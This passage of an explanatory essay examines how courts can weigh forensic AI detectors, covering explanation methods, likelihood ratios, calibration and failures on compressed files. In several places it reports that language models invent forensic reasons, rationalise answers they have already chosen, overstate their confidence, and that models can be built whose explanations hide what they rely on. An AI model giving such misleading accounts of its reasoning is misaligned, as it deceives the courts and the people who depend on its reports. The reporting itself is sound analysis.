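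The credit SHAP gives an input depends partly on how the detector treats invoices unlike the disputed one. Suppose a detector uses only the invoice amount and gives an invoice for 9,900 euros a score of 0.50, which is also the comparison group's average. SHAP then gives the amount a credit of zero. The credit is zero if the detector gives every invoice 0.50. It is also zero if the score jumps to 0.90 at 9,950 euros and lower scores elsewhere keep the average at 0.50.

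The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to behave in all these ways, as neural networks generally are. For a model that is a weighted sum, factor scores do reveal how the output responds. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and factor scores might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of them tables and three of them images. They used factor scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

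A ledger is a table, so LIME may be the better tool for this kind of question about an invoice. But Bilodeau and colleagues caution that without strong extra knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can know in advance whether it will work. They recommend changing the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90 per cent of cases where a model is sensitive to a small change in ten inputs, without any false alarms. A narrow question takes far fewer runs. An expert can find out whether the detector would have flagged the disputed invoice at 9,000 euros by running it once.

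A factor score can also be faithful to the detector and still mislead people about forgery. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to a "suppressor", an input with no statistical link to the model's target. Suppose forged digits tend to be slightly too tall, but digits also look taller when the office scanner magnifies the page. A good detector would use the magnification to correct the digit height. The magnification then gets a factor score, although it is the same on average for genuine and forged invoices. A juror who sees "scan magnification" on the chart may wrongly conclude that forgers enlarge their documents.

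Researchers have also developed explanations specifically for anomaly detectors. Siddiqui and colleagues show an analyst an item's features one at a time, until the analyst can decide whether it is a real anomaly. One of their methods starts with the feature that looks most unusual on its own, then repeatedly adds the feature that makes the combination look most unusual. They judge an explanation by how few features an analyst needs to recognise a true anomaly. They accept that the procedure may not help an analyst clear a normal item more quickly. The analyst would see the most incriminating details first even if the detector had wrongly flagged a genuine invoice.

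### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan because of an income of £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Nobody needs to describe the inside of the model to make such a statement. In a formula, if x is the original item, the explanation is the item x′ that

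minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′,

where f is the model, y′ is the outcome someone wants, and d measures how different the two items are. This compact version comes from Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, who found that eight US judges ignored such statements. To calculate the answer, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ with the lowest value of

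λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target, and the software raises λ until the result comes close enough.

They suggest measuring distance by dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between an item's value and the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

In the invented example, the disputed invoice is for 9,900 euros, and the supplier's bank account changed 12 days earlier. The detector flags scores of 0.80 or more. Suppose the score would fall just below 0.80 if the amount were 300 euros lower or if the account change were 30 days older. If the MAD is 1,000 euros for amounts and 200 days for account changes, the distances are 300/1,000 = 0.30 and 30/200 = 0.15. The second distance is smaller, so the explanation is: "If the bank account had changed 42 days before the invoice instead of 12, the detector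 would not have flagged it."

This statement shows how near the invoice was to the threshold, which a score of 0.90 doesn't make clear. It also gives counsel a date to check, because a one-month error in recording the account change would be enough to explain the flag. Wachter and colleagues consider checking for such errors an important use of counterfactuals. This use also partly answers the objection that a counterfactual may describe an impossible invoice, such as one whose total no longer equals the sum of its lines. A typing error often affects only one field, so changing one field at a time is a reasonable way to look for it.

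An invoice's closeness to the threshold does not show that it is probably genuine, because a careful forger may also produce an invoice that only just triggers the detector. To estimate how likely such an invoice is to be genuine, someone would have to check many flagged invoices that were similarly close to the threshold and count how many had been altered.

The nearest change also depends on how the expert measures distance. If the MAD for amounts were 3,000 euros instead of 1,000, perhaps because the expert calculated it from a different set of invoices, lowering the amount would have a distance of 0.10. The explanation would then give the amount as the reason and leave out the bank account.

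Wachter and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With a simple distance that ignored the scale of each input, the what-if statement for one student raised a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4 to reach the target prediction. Another student's statement gave an average of −1.6. When the researchers divided each change by that input's MAD, the first student's grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9, which is at least possible.

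In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that race affected the network's predictions for them. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the network was the same. A counterfactual can therefore prove that an input mattered, but inputs it leaves out may have mattered too. For example, the statement about the bank account does not show that the detector ignored the supplier's country. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which would make such omissions less likely.

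Counterfactuals work less well for the scanned image. The smallest change that clears a scan may be a scatter of pixel changes too faint to see. A judge would learn that the detector is fragile, but not which part of the scan looked forged.

### Reasons written by a language model

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, so it can describe in writing what looks wrong with a scan. *REVEAL* (2025) prompts such models in two ways. One asks about eight aspects of the whole picture, including whether it obeys the laws of physics. The other divides the picture into nine labelled blocks and asks for reasoning about each. *ForenX* (2025) produces a verdict and an analysis that "resonates with human reasoning". Its developers checked the explanations with subjective evaluations, which measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

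Suppose two systems explain why a disputed scan looks altered. The first produces the explanation, "The digits in the amount seem slightly out of keeping with the rest of the page." The second produces, "Image noise in the amount field is 2.4 times the level elsewhere on the page. Three of 500 genuine scans from this scanner had a ratio above 2." Both explanations are fluent, but only the second gives a measurement that another expert can repeat. Its figure of three in 500 also gives the test a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Guess, Escalate* that a forensic explanation should identify the signal, describe how it was measured, and explain why it indicates manipulation.

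This is hard for current language models. Boato and colleagues consider the models' analysis limited to flaws in what a picture shows, such as impossible shadows, while many forensic traces are faint patterns of noise or compression. According to *HEDGE* (2026), models that write reasons generally detect fakes less robustly than specialised detectors, and tend to rely on features of the scene that may not be there. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) adds that a model without good visual evidence can exploit patterns in the wording of its training examples. It may learn to write a typical forensic report without learning to examine an image.

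Training can make this worse. When developers train a model to write forensic reasons, they may use explanations written with extra information, such as knowing that an image is fake, but the model later has only the image. *Not Every Cue Is Evidence* (2026) criticises earlier methods for never checking whether the image alone supports each reason before using it for training. Methods that reward good explanations often rate the response as a whole, so a response can score well even if one of its details is unsupported. A model might learn to report a compression mismatch that nobody could find in the image.

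*ForgeryVCR* (2026) sets out a way to count invented reasons. A second language model receives the original image, the pictures that forensic tools made from it, and the written reasoning. It answers three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the image support what the text says about it?
2. Do the tools' pictures support what the text says about them?
3. Does the text agree with the final verdict?

A single "no" counts as a hallucination. This test is stricter than asking people whether they like an explanation, but the second model may make the same visual mistakes as the first. A text could also pass all three checks without being faithful. For example, if the text says the amount field is blurred and it is, the answer to the first question is yes, even if the model based its verdict on the company logo.

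Tan (2026), in *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, similarly criticises earlier systems for explaining a verdict the model has already reached. Tan's system chooses among 22 forensic tools over several rounds and uses their results to reach a verdict. On six sets of edited images from outside its training data, it scored 78.5 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of forgeries caught with the share of flags that are correct. That was 11.8 points higher than the best competing language model. Tan reports that the system's explanations are also substantially more faithful. The F1 score doesn't show how often the system wrongly flags genuine images.

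Even if a system runs its tools first, their results may not decide the verdict. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) cites research reporting that language models often choose an answer and then construct an argument for it. An expert could test for this by changing the noise measurement from 2.4 to 1.0 and rerunning the rest of the system. If the verdict stays the same and the system gives another reason for it, the measurement probably wasn't decisive.

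Written answers about documents are easier to check. In *CHARLIE*, Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model system at the forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District. It extracts facts from a collection of reports by running a separate query for each fact in each document, and it stores each answer with a link to its source. The institute has used it on a yearly set of about 2,000 traffic accident reports. If a system like this produced the answer that a supplier had changed banks on 3 March, counsel could open the supplier's letter and check. The answer could still misstate the letter, but the link makes such a mistake easy to find.

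### Forensic agents and corroboration

Boato and colleagues propose a forensic agent, software that would manage the whole examination. It would check a file's format, history and metadata, choose suitable detectors, and combine their results while allowing for each detector's reliability. It would record every model, version and setting so that someone else could repeat the work. When the evidence is weak or the detectors conflict, it would give no verdict and pass the case to a person.

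Three of the five authors work for Truebees, a company in Trento, and the article presents a plan without testing it. The plan has clear advantages over a detector that must label every item "real" or "fake". In the invented example, if the agent gave no verdict on 150 of the 198 genuine invoices that the detector flags, an auditor could examine those 150 before anyone made an accusation. But an agent that identifies doubtful cases by disagreement among its detectors will miss those in which all the detectors make the same mistake, such as reacting to the file format.

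Ali measured how much agreement between detectors helps. He calls the approach abductive, which means choosing the explanation that best fits several pieces of evidence. He ran three openly available detectors on 2,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 human-made images from the photo site Flickr.

| Condition for a flag | AI images caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
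| Detector A flags it | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| Detector B flags it | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Detector C flags it | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| At least one flags it | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two flag it | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three flag it | 6.5% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to agree cut the false-positive rate far more than the share of fakes caught. Requiring all three removed every false alarm but missed nearly all the fakes. (With no false alarms in 2,000 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.18 per cent, by Ali's calculation.)

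However, the detectors' mistakes were not independent. If they had been, about 19 genuine images would have received two or more flags, but 33 did. Ali measured how often the detectors caught the same fakes and found fairly low correlations, but a person wrongly accused of fabricating an image needs to know how often the detectors flag the same genuine images.

A single good detector may also be better than a vote. On a smaller set of 200 AI images and 200 genuine ones, Ali added a commercial detector from Hive and a check for OpenAI's watermark. Hive's detector alone caught 84 per cent of the fakes with no false alarms. Requiring any two of the five methods to agree caught 91.5 per cent but wrongly flagged four genuine images. Hive's detector probably had an advantage, because it seems to have been trained on images from this generator. Ali leaves open whether one detector with a stricter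 threshold could match the vote.

The genuine images date from 2004 to 2014, so the false-positive rates may not apply to photographs from a current phone, let alone to a scanned invoice. To use this method in the invented case, an expert would have to measure how often the detectors agree on genuine scans from the same office.

Ali compares his approach to Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source for every crucial fact. Three detectors that examine the same image meet that requirement only weakly, because they are more like three opinions on one document. A watermark comes closer, because the company that generated the image put it there. The watermark check found a mark in 36 of the 200 AI images and in none of the genuine ones. Finding a watermark is therefore strong evidence that an image came from the generator, but not finding one is weak evidence that it didn't.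 OpenAI seems to have begun adding the marks on 25 April 2026, partway through the week from which Ali collected his images. Even among the AI images posted from that day on, the check found no mark in about a third.

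## What does a confidence figure tell a judge?

Ali measured detectors on thousands of images, but an expert's report on the disputed invoice may reduce everything to one line, such as "confidence: 92 per cent". At least six different numbers can appear under that label. In the invented example they might be:

| Number | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.92 | The image model's output for the scan, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
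| False-positive rate | 2% | The share of genuine invoices that the detector flags |
| p-value | 0.005 | The chance that a genuine invoice would score at least as high |
| Likelihood ratio | 45 | How many times more probable a flag is for an altered invoice than for a genuine one |
| Calibrated probability | 31% | The share of altered invoices among those the detector flags |
| Probability that somebody altered this invoice | depends on the other evidence | What the court has to judge |

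Subtracting an error figure from 100 per cent can make it sound more impressive. A false-positive rate of 2 per cent becomes "98 per cent confidence" and a p-value of 0.005 becomes "99.5 per cent confidence", but neither is the chance that somebody altered the invoice.

### Why 0.92 is not a 92 per cent chance

Some scores are not probabilities. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026) describes a program that checks PDF files, including invoices, with eight modules that examine features such as metadata, fonts and images. The program weights the modules' results and combines them into a risk score. It is useful that a reader can see which modules raised the score, but doubling the weight for fonts would give a file with odd fonts a higher score even though the file was no more likely to be a forgery. Innocently saving an invoice in a different program may also trigger several modules,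 because it can change the file's metadata, fonts and structure together.

A neural network's score looks more like a probability, and it may behave like one on the makers' own test data. Suppose they test the image model on 1,000 altered scans and 1,000 genuine ones. A hundred of these score about 0.92, and 92 of the hundred are altered, so the score is perfectly calibrated at that level. The hundred include 9.2 per cent of the altered scans and 0.8 per cent of the genuine ones. If those rates hold for the company's invoices, about 9 of the 100 altered ones will score about 0.92, and so will about 79 of the 9,900 genuine ones. A score of 0.92 now means roughly a 10 per cent chance of alteration, because altered invoices are much rarer here than altered scans were in the test.

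Language models' ratings of their own confidence can be further off. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four models on 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, including receipts and invoices, and 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. Each model answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" and rated its confidence from 1 to 7. GPT-5.1 was right 65 per cent of the time at level 5 but only 29 per cent at level 7. If level 7 counts as certainty, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.20 for 136 lay people.

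That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the people saw equal numbers of real and fake images, while six in seven of the models' images were fake and GPT-5.1 usually answered "real". About 20 per cent of its "real" answers were right on this set. At the same error rates, about 60 per cent would have been right on a balanced set. That is still far below what a rating of 6 or 7 suggests, and GPT-5.1 gave one of those ratings 87 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better. The confidence scores of specialised forensic software are not necessarily more reliable. Boato and colleagues write that these scores are rarely calibrated, and that nobody knows much about how they behave on unfamiliar data.

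### From a flag to a probability

The ledger detector's flag is easier to interpret, because the example gives the rates at which it flags both altered and genuine invoices. Of the 288 invoices it flags, 90, or 31 per cent, are altered. Most of the flagged invoices are genuine, even though the detector flags 90 per cent of altered invoices and only 2 per cent of genuine ones, because there are far more genuine invoices to begin with.

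The likelihood ratio measures the weight of the flag separately from how common forgery is:

LR = P(flag | altered) / P(flag | genuine) = 0.90 / 0.02 = 45

Bayes' rule then combines it with the starting odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR

Before the flag, the odds that an invoice is altered are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. After the flag, they are 45 to 99, which is a probability of 45/(45 + 99), or 31 per cent again. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.98, or about 0.1, which lowers the chance of alteration from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

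The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the probability of the evidence if a person is innocent as the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence. Someone would commit it here by arguing that, because the detector flags only 2 per cent of genuine invoices, this flagged invoice has only a 2 per cent chance of being genuine. Before any other evidence is considered, the chance that it is genuine is 69 per cent.

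Xu and Vinci (2023), in *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It*, describe this mistake in the murder trial of Sally Clark, a lawyer whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998. The paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of one natural cot death at 1 in 8,543 and multiplied the figure by itself to get about 1 in 73 million. Multiplying is valid only if the deaths were independent, but brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent. The jury needed to compare it with the chance that a mother murders two babies, which is also tiny. Statisticians who later studied the case found natural deaths more likely than murder. Clark spent three years in prison before her second appeal succeeded. The figure of 1 in 342 million in Lucia de Berk's case was easy to misread in the same way.

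The flag has raised the chance of alteration from 1 per cent to 31 per cent, which is a good reason to look for more evidence. Counsel for the supplier would make the opposite mistake if they argued that the flag is worthless because most flags are wrong.

An accuracy figure is no substitute for the likelihood ratio. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested several detectors, and a program that combines their scores, on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 AI-generated faces. The best single detector and the combination were both 94.7 per cent accurate, but their mistakes differed:

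| | Fakes caught | Genuine faces wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that a flagged face is fake, if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 901 | about 7 | about 129 | 57% |
| Combination | 960 | about 66 | about 15 | 13% |

(The last three columns follow from the rates that Singh and colleagues report. With only seven false alarms, the 129 is very rough.)

The same arithmetic applies to human opinion. In the study by Tan and colleagues, lay people called 71 per cent of the fake receipts and lists fake, but also 51 per cent of the genuine ones. Their opinion that an item was fake therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so it should hardly have changed anyone's view of whether the item was fake.

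### Starting odds and other evidence

The 31 per cent figure applies only if nothing else is known about the invoice. Other evidence can change it greatly, even when the detector's output is the same. Suppose a bookkeeper has admitted altering half the invoices in the folder that held this one. The starting odds of alteration are then 1 to 1, and the flag raises the chance to 45/46, or about 98 per cent. Suppose instead that the supplier's own copy shows the same amount, and that the court considers this 20 times more probable if the invoice is genuine than if it was altered. The starting odds fall to 1 to 1,980, and the flag raises the chance to only about 2 per cent.

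Courts already reason in this way without numbers. *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), by the law firm Blakes, describes R. v. Flett, a Canadian case in which the defence argued that Snapchat videos of someone brandishing a handgun might be deepfakes. The court relied partly on testimony that the videos matched the accused's appearance at the time of arrest. A match is more likely if the videos are real, so it lowers the odds of fabrication before anyone runs a detector.

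Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only when the pieces of evidence do not repeat each other. The earlier rule about approval limits and bank accounts shows how large the error can be. Half of the invoices that fit the rule are altered, so a judge who knows that the disputed invoice fits it might fairly start from odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the flag's likelihood ratio of 45 would give a 98 per cent chance of alteration. But the detector also flags at least 90 per cent of the genuine invoices that fit the rule, so the flag mostly repeats what the judge has already learned from the amount and the bank account. Within this group, a flag has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the chance of alteration is at most 53 per cent.

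Some critics object to any use of likelihood ratios, saying that they "usurp the jury's function" and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci, who discusses the objection in *Algorithms on Trial* in connection with software that interprets mixed DNA samples, replies that the critics misunderstand what an expert's opinion contributes to a trial. She seems right about the ratio itself, because a likelihood ratio of 45 leaves the court to choose the starting odds. An expert who testifies to a probability of "31 per cent" has already chosen them.

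But the critics also object that the laboratory chooses which innocent explanation to compare with the prosecution's, and this objection is stronger. The figure of 45 compares altered invoices with genuine invoices in general. If the defence is that an honest supplier changed banks and happened to bill just under the limit, the relevant figure is about 1.1. An expert should therefore state which two explanations the ratio compares, and recalculate it if the defence proposes a different innocent explanation.

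### A p-value from genuine invoices alone

A company may have thousands of genuine invoices and no known forgeries. An expert can then calculate a conformal p-value, which compares the disputed item's score with the scores of n genuine reference items that played no part in training the detector:

p = (1 + number of reference items that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

When 4 of 999 reference invoices score at least as high as the disputed one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, because the disputed invoice is included in both counts. If that invoice is genuine and arose in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being among the top five. Ties can only reduce that chance. This holds for any detector, however opaque, and for any distribution of scores.

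The reference invoices have to be comparable with the disputed one. If they are all typed and the exhibit is handwritten, a low p-value may reflect only the handwriting. Reusing the detector's training invoices as the reference set is also a mistake, because a detector tends to give low scores to invoices it was trained on, which makes other invoices look more unusual than they are.

A p-value of 0.005 means that about 50 of the company's 9,900 genuine invoices (0.5 per cent) would look at least as odd as this one. An auditor who searched the whole file for the oddest invoices would expect to find them even if nobody had altered anything. The same p-value is stronger evidence if somebody had picked out this invoice for an unrelated reason before running the detector, because the starting odds that it was altered are higher and it was not chosen for its oddness.

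A detector trained only on normal data can supply a p-value but not a likelihood ratio. The ratio also requires the probability that an altered invoice would score so high, and no amount of genuine data reveals that. The possibilities are wide open:

| Share of altered invoices that score at least as high | Likelihood ratio, with p = 0.005 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 200 |
| 60% | 120 |
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 |

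In the last row, forgers copy ordinary invoices so carefully that the forgeries look more normal than honest invoices do, which makes a high score evidence that the invoice is genuine. To find out which row applies, somebody has to collect forgeries or make some. The reliability of the resulting ratio depends on how closely those forgeries resemble what a real forger would have produced.

Boato and colleagues recommend related conformal methods for systems that may decline to answer, because these methods can limit the error rate among the cases the system decides. The limit applies to the average over many comparable cases, so it does not guarantee anything about a single invoice.

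### Checking the figures

Researchers check stated probabilities with a calibration plot. They sort test items into groups by stated probability, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot each group's average stated probability against the share of its items that are altered. If the method is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If only 60 per cent of the items with a stated probability near 0.9 are altered, the method is overconfident and the point for that group lies well below the diagonal.

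A detector can rank items very well and still fail this check. Given one fake and one genuine face picked at random from the set Singh and colleagues used, the best single detector would score the fake higher 99.6 per cent of the time. Yet the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.127. The researchers then fitted a correction that replaces each raw score with a probability learned from faces known to be fake or genuine, while keeping the scores in order. The gap fell to 0.008 and the ranking hardly changed. Good calibration is therefore easy to achieve where suitable data exist. But half of those faces were fake, so the corrected probabilities would be far too high for a company where 1 per cent of invoices are altered.

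Forensic scientists often check likelihood ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed in 2006 for speaker recognition:

Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over altered items + average of log₂(1 + LR) over genuine items ]

The cost rises a lot when an altered item gets a small ratio or a genuine item gets a large one. A perfect method would have a cost of 0. A method that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a cost of exactly 1, so any method with a higher cost is worse than having none. Because the formula averages altered and genuine items separately, the result does not depend on how many of each the test contains.

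For the invented detector, the likelihood ratio is 45 with a flag and about 0.1 without one. The average logarithmic penalty is about 0.37 over the altered invoices and 0.25 over the genuine ones. Cllr is the mean of these two averages, about 0.31.

This single figure can hide a serious exaggeration. If the expert reported a ratio of 4,500 instead of 45 for every flag, Cllr would rise only to about 0.36, because the detector flags so few genuine invoices. But for a supplier whose invoice was one of those 198 false alarms, the apparent chance that it had been altered would rise from 31 to 98 per cent. A court should also ask how often genuine test items received a ratio as high as the one in the report.

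Validation has to test the whole procedure used in the case. Singh and colleagues' program examines a PDF page by page and flags the document if it flags any page. Suppose a detector that works this way flags 90 per cent of altered pages and 2 per cent of genuine ones, and its errors on different pages are independent. It will flag about 18 per cent of genuine ten-page documents. If a forger alters one of the ten pages, it will flag the document about 92 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is about 5, compared with 45 for a single page.

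The size of the test matters too. In the study by Tan and colleagues, none of the four language models called any of the 200 genuine photographs synthetic, but with a sample that size, a model's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.1 caught 32 per cent of the fakes, so an expert could cautiously claim that its answer "synthetic" has a likelihood ratio of about 20 on these images, but not that the answer is always right.

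### Compressed copies and lost metadata

Laboratories usually test detectors on clean files, but exhibits have often passed through several phones and websites. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, says in Global News' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* that a social media site compresses an image and probably strips out its metadata. The original is likely to be gone by the time somebody sues, perhaps three years later. Emailing a file from person to person can also change it.

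Singh and colleagues ran their combined program on 50 genuine and 30 AI-generated images, nearly all of them screenshots. Its accuracy was 50 per cent, down from 94.7 per cent on faces. Labelling every image genuine would have been 62.5 per cent accurate. With only 80 images, the program's true performance is uncertain, but the results gave no evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart.

They then found a likely reason to doubt the 94.7 per cent also. In the sample of face files they checked, every genuine photograph had been saved with one JPEG compression setting and every fake with another. A program could have sorted them by reading the start of each file, without analysing the face. Taking a screenshot removes that difference, so the collapse may mean that the detectors had relied on compression, or it may mean that they failed on a new kind of picture. The researchers have not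 repeated the test with all the faces saved at the same setting, which would help to separate the two explanations.

Video detectors have similar trouble with new material. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested two general-purpose detectors in *FakeI2V-Bench*. On one collection of varied scenes, the detectors ranked fake videos above genuine ones about 94 per cent of the time. On two collections of faces, they did so between 49 and 54 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

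In the invented example, suppose the 90 per cent detection rate and 2 per cent false-alarm rate come from original scans, while the exhibit is a photograph of a printout sent through a messaging app. If the detector catches only 45 per cent of altered invoices in such images and wrongly flags 9 per cent of genuine ones, the likelihood ratio is 5. A flagged invoice then has a 5 per cent chance of having been altered, down from 31 per cent. The detector's output does not show this drop, because only the error rates have changed.

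An expert could measure the right rates by taking genuine invoices from the same office and altered versions, printing and photographing them all, and sending them through the same app. If nobody knows what happened to the exhibit, the expert can try several plausible histories and report the range of results. Missing metadata is weak evidence in either direction, because the app would have removed it from a genuine file too.

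### The Canadian voting tool

Grossman and Ebrahim Bagheri, of the University of Toronto, lead a project to build a detector that courts could use. The research institute CIFAR (2025) announced the project in November 2025. According to Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, the tool will be free and open-source, and its intended users include judges, clerks and people without a lawyer. The team planned to train it on real documents and images paired with closely matched fakes, and to hold contests in which outsiders try to create forgeries it can't detect. The tool should give a confidence score and specific reasons, such as odd shadows or inconsistent time stamps.

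The aims are fairly modest. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* says the tool should support human judgment, not replace it. Vered Shwartz, a computer scientist on the team, told UBC News' *AI in the law* (2026) that it would not be 100 per cent accurate but would improve on what exists. Grossman said early on that two years would be enough for a "minimum viable product" but not a permanent solution, according to paNOW. She pointed out that people who bring fake videos to family court tend to make them with a phone and a free program, so an imperfect tool could still catch many of them.

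By October 2026, nearly halfway through the two years, the team had built a system in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Grossman, who called the task "almost daunting", told Global News that she had tried the system twice in real situations, and that both times the algorithms' results agreed too little to help.

Two attempts are far too few to estimate how often the tool will fail, and the report does not give the votes or say whether the items were genuine. But the result fits the other evidence about files from outside the laboratory. Pairing each real item with a close fake should stop the algorithms from learning the subject of the picture instead of the signs of forgery. It will not help with compression unless the team also saves and shares both versions in the same way.

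### What disagreement should convey

If the tool's vote is split and it gives no verdict, the court should stay at its starting odds, provided that splits are equally common among genuine and fake items. For an ordinary invoice in the example, that means a 1 per cent chance of fabrication, not 50 per cent. If fakes produce split votes more often than genuine items do, a split is weak evidence of fabrication, and only a test on items with known answers can show how weak.

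Ali's results for three detectors make such a calculation possible. They give the share of AI-generated and genuine images that received each number of flags:

| Detectors that flag the image | AI images | Genuine images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 79.3% | 0.05 |
| Exactly one | 26.2% | 19.0% | 1.4 |
| Exactly two | 63.0% | 1.7% | about 37 |
| All three | 6.5% | 0% | at least 36 |

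(The last ratio uses Ali's upper limit of 0.18 per cent for the false-positive rate.)

The detectors disagree in both middle rows, but one flag out of three is almost no evidence, while two out of three is strong evidence. Reporting two flags as "inconclusive" would therefore discard useful information. These ratios apply only to Ali's three detectors and to images like his, and they don't account for which detector raised the flag. Detector C hardly ever flagged a genuine image, so a lone flag from C probably means more than one from A, which flagged genuine images far more often.

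The expert should therefore list each detector's result, the kind of trace it is designed to detect, and its error rates on files like the exhibit. Sometimes the list will show that apparently conflicting results are compatible. If one detector is designed for AI-generated pictures and another for pasted regions, a real scan with a pasted digit should trigger only the second. A combined score would hide this difference, and Boato and colleagues criticise such scores as opaque even when the combination outperforms the individual detectors.

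Agreement between systems can mislead as well. If the four language models in the study by Tan and colleagues had made their mistakes independently, all four would have missed the same fake about 10 per cent of the time. In fact, they did so 38.8 per cent of the time. Three specialised detectors did even worse on the same images, catching none, 1.2 per cent and 9.2 per cent of the fakes. If all three had passed a photograph as genuine, their agreement would have been almost no evidence that it was, because they passed nearly every fake too.

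A combined score can also hide the failure of some detectors. Singh and colleagues fed their program a single-pixel image, which four of its five scoring components could not process. The fifth gave it 0.019, meaning almost certainly genuine, but the program's combined score was 0.9985, meaning almost certainly fake. Nobody had trained the combining step on cases with missing scores, and it happened to count missing scores as strong evidence of fakery. The program did warn that some detectors had failed, but an expert who copied only the number into a report would have omitted that warning.

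In an earlier fault, the same program lost three of its five scores without warning on one type of Apple computer, and gave the same document a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. Singh and colleagues now recommend that the program give no verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector have returned a score. Under that rule, the program would not have reported the 0.9985 for the single pixel, though two working detectors could still be wrong.

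## Can opposing counsel test an explanation?

The party that relies on an anomaly finding usually hires the expert, and the expert chooses the explanation method, its settings and the examples to show the court. Suppose the company's expert in the invented example tries four explanation methods, each with five comparison groups and three settings, which produces 60 explanations of one flag. If each had a 5 per cent chance of attributing the flag to the amount when the amount hardly mattered, and these chances were independent, the expert would find at least one such explanation about 95 per cent of the time. Real explanations of the same flag would overlap considerably, so the true figure would be lower, but opposing counsel can't estimate that figure from the single chart in the expert's report.

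### Explanations between opponents

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge. A lawsuit over an invoice is adversarial too.

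Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decisions have no single correct explanation for an examiner to look for, which makes the conflict of interest matter more. Sanity checks can rule out methods that ignore the model, but they can't show whether LIME or SHAP is "more correct", because the two measure different things. The provider can therefore choose the method, its settings, the comparison data and even the model.

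An explanation can depend on the choice of model. On records of diabetes patients, two different kinds of model agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet their SHAP scores could differ considerably for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP charts of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those of a classifier trained on random labels, which was right only 36 per cent of the time. A judge therefore can't tell from a normal-looking chart that the model behind it works. Bordt and colleagues illustrate both points with charts for individual patients and don't measure how often these things happen.

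Counterfactuals leave even more room for choice. For each person in a set of German credit records with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different changes that would have reversed the decision. When they tried a typical person's counterfactuals from one model on another that had reached the same decision, fewer than half reversed it. Researchers have also shown that someone can build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

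Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. An examiner who can't run it has no way to tell whether the explanations relate to the model at all. (Their argument concerns explanations of single decisions about tabular data, and they expect much of it not to apply to interpretable models, though they know of no research that checks this.)

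*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) is more favourable to explanations. It says that in some settings they are essential "windows" over the model, without which nobody could contest a decision, but it accepts that factor scores and counterfactuals can't always provide grounds for a challenge.

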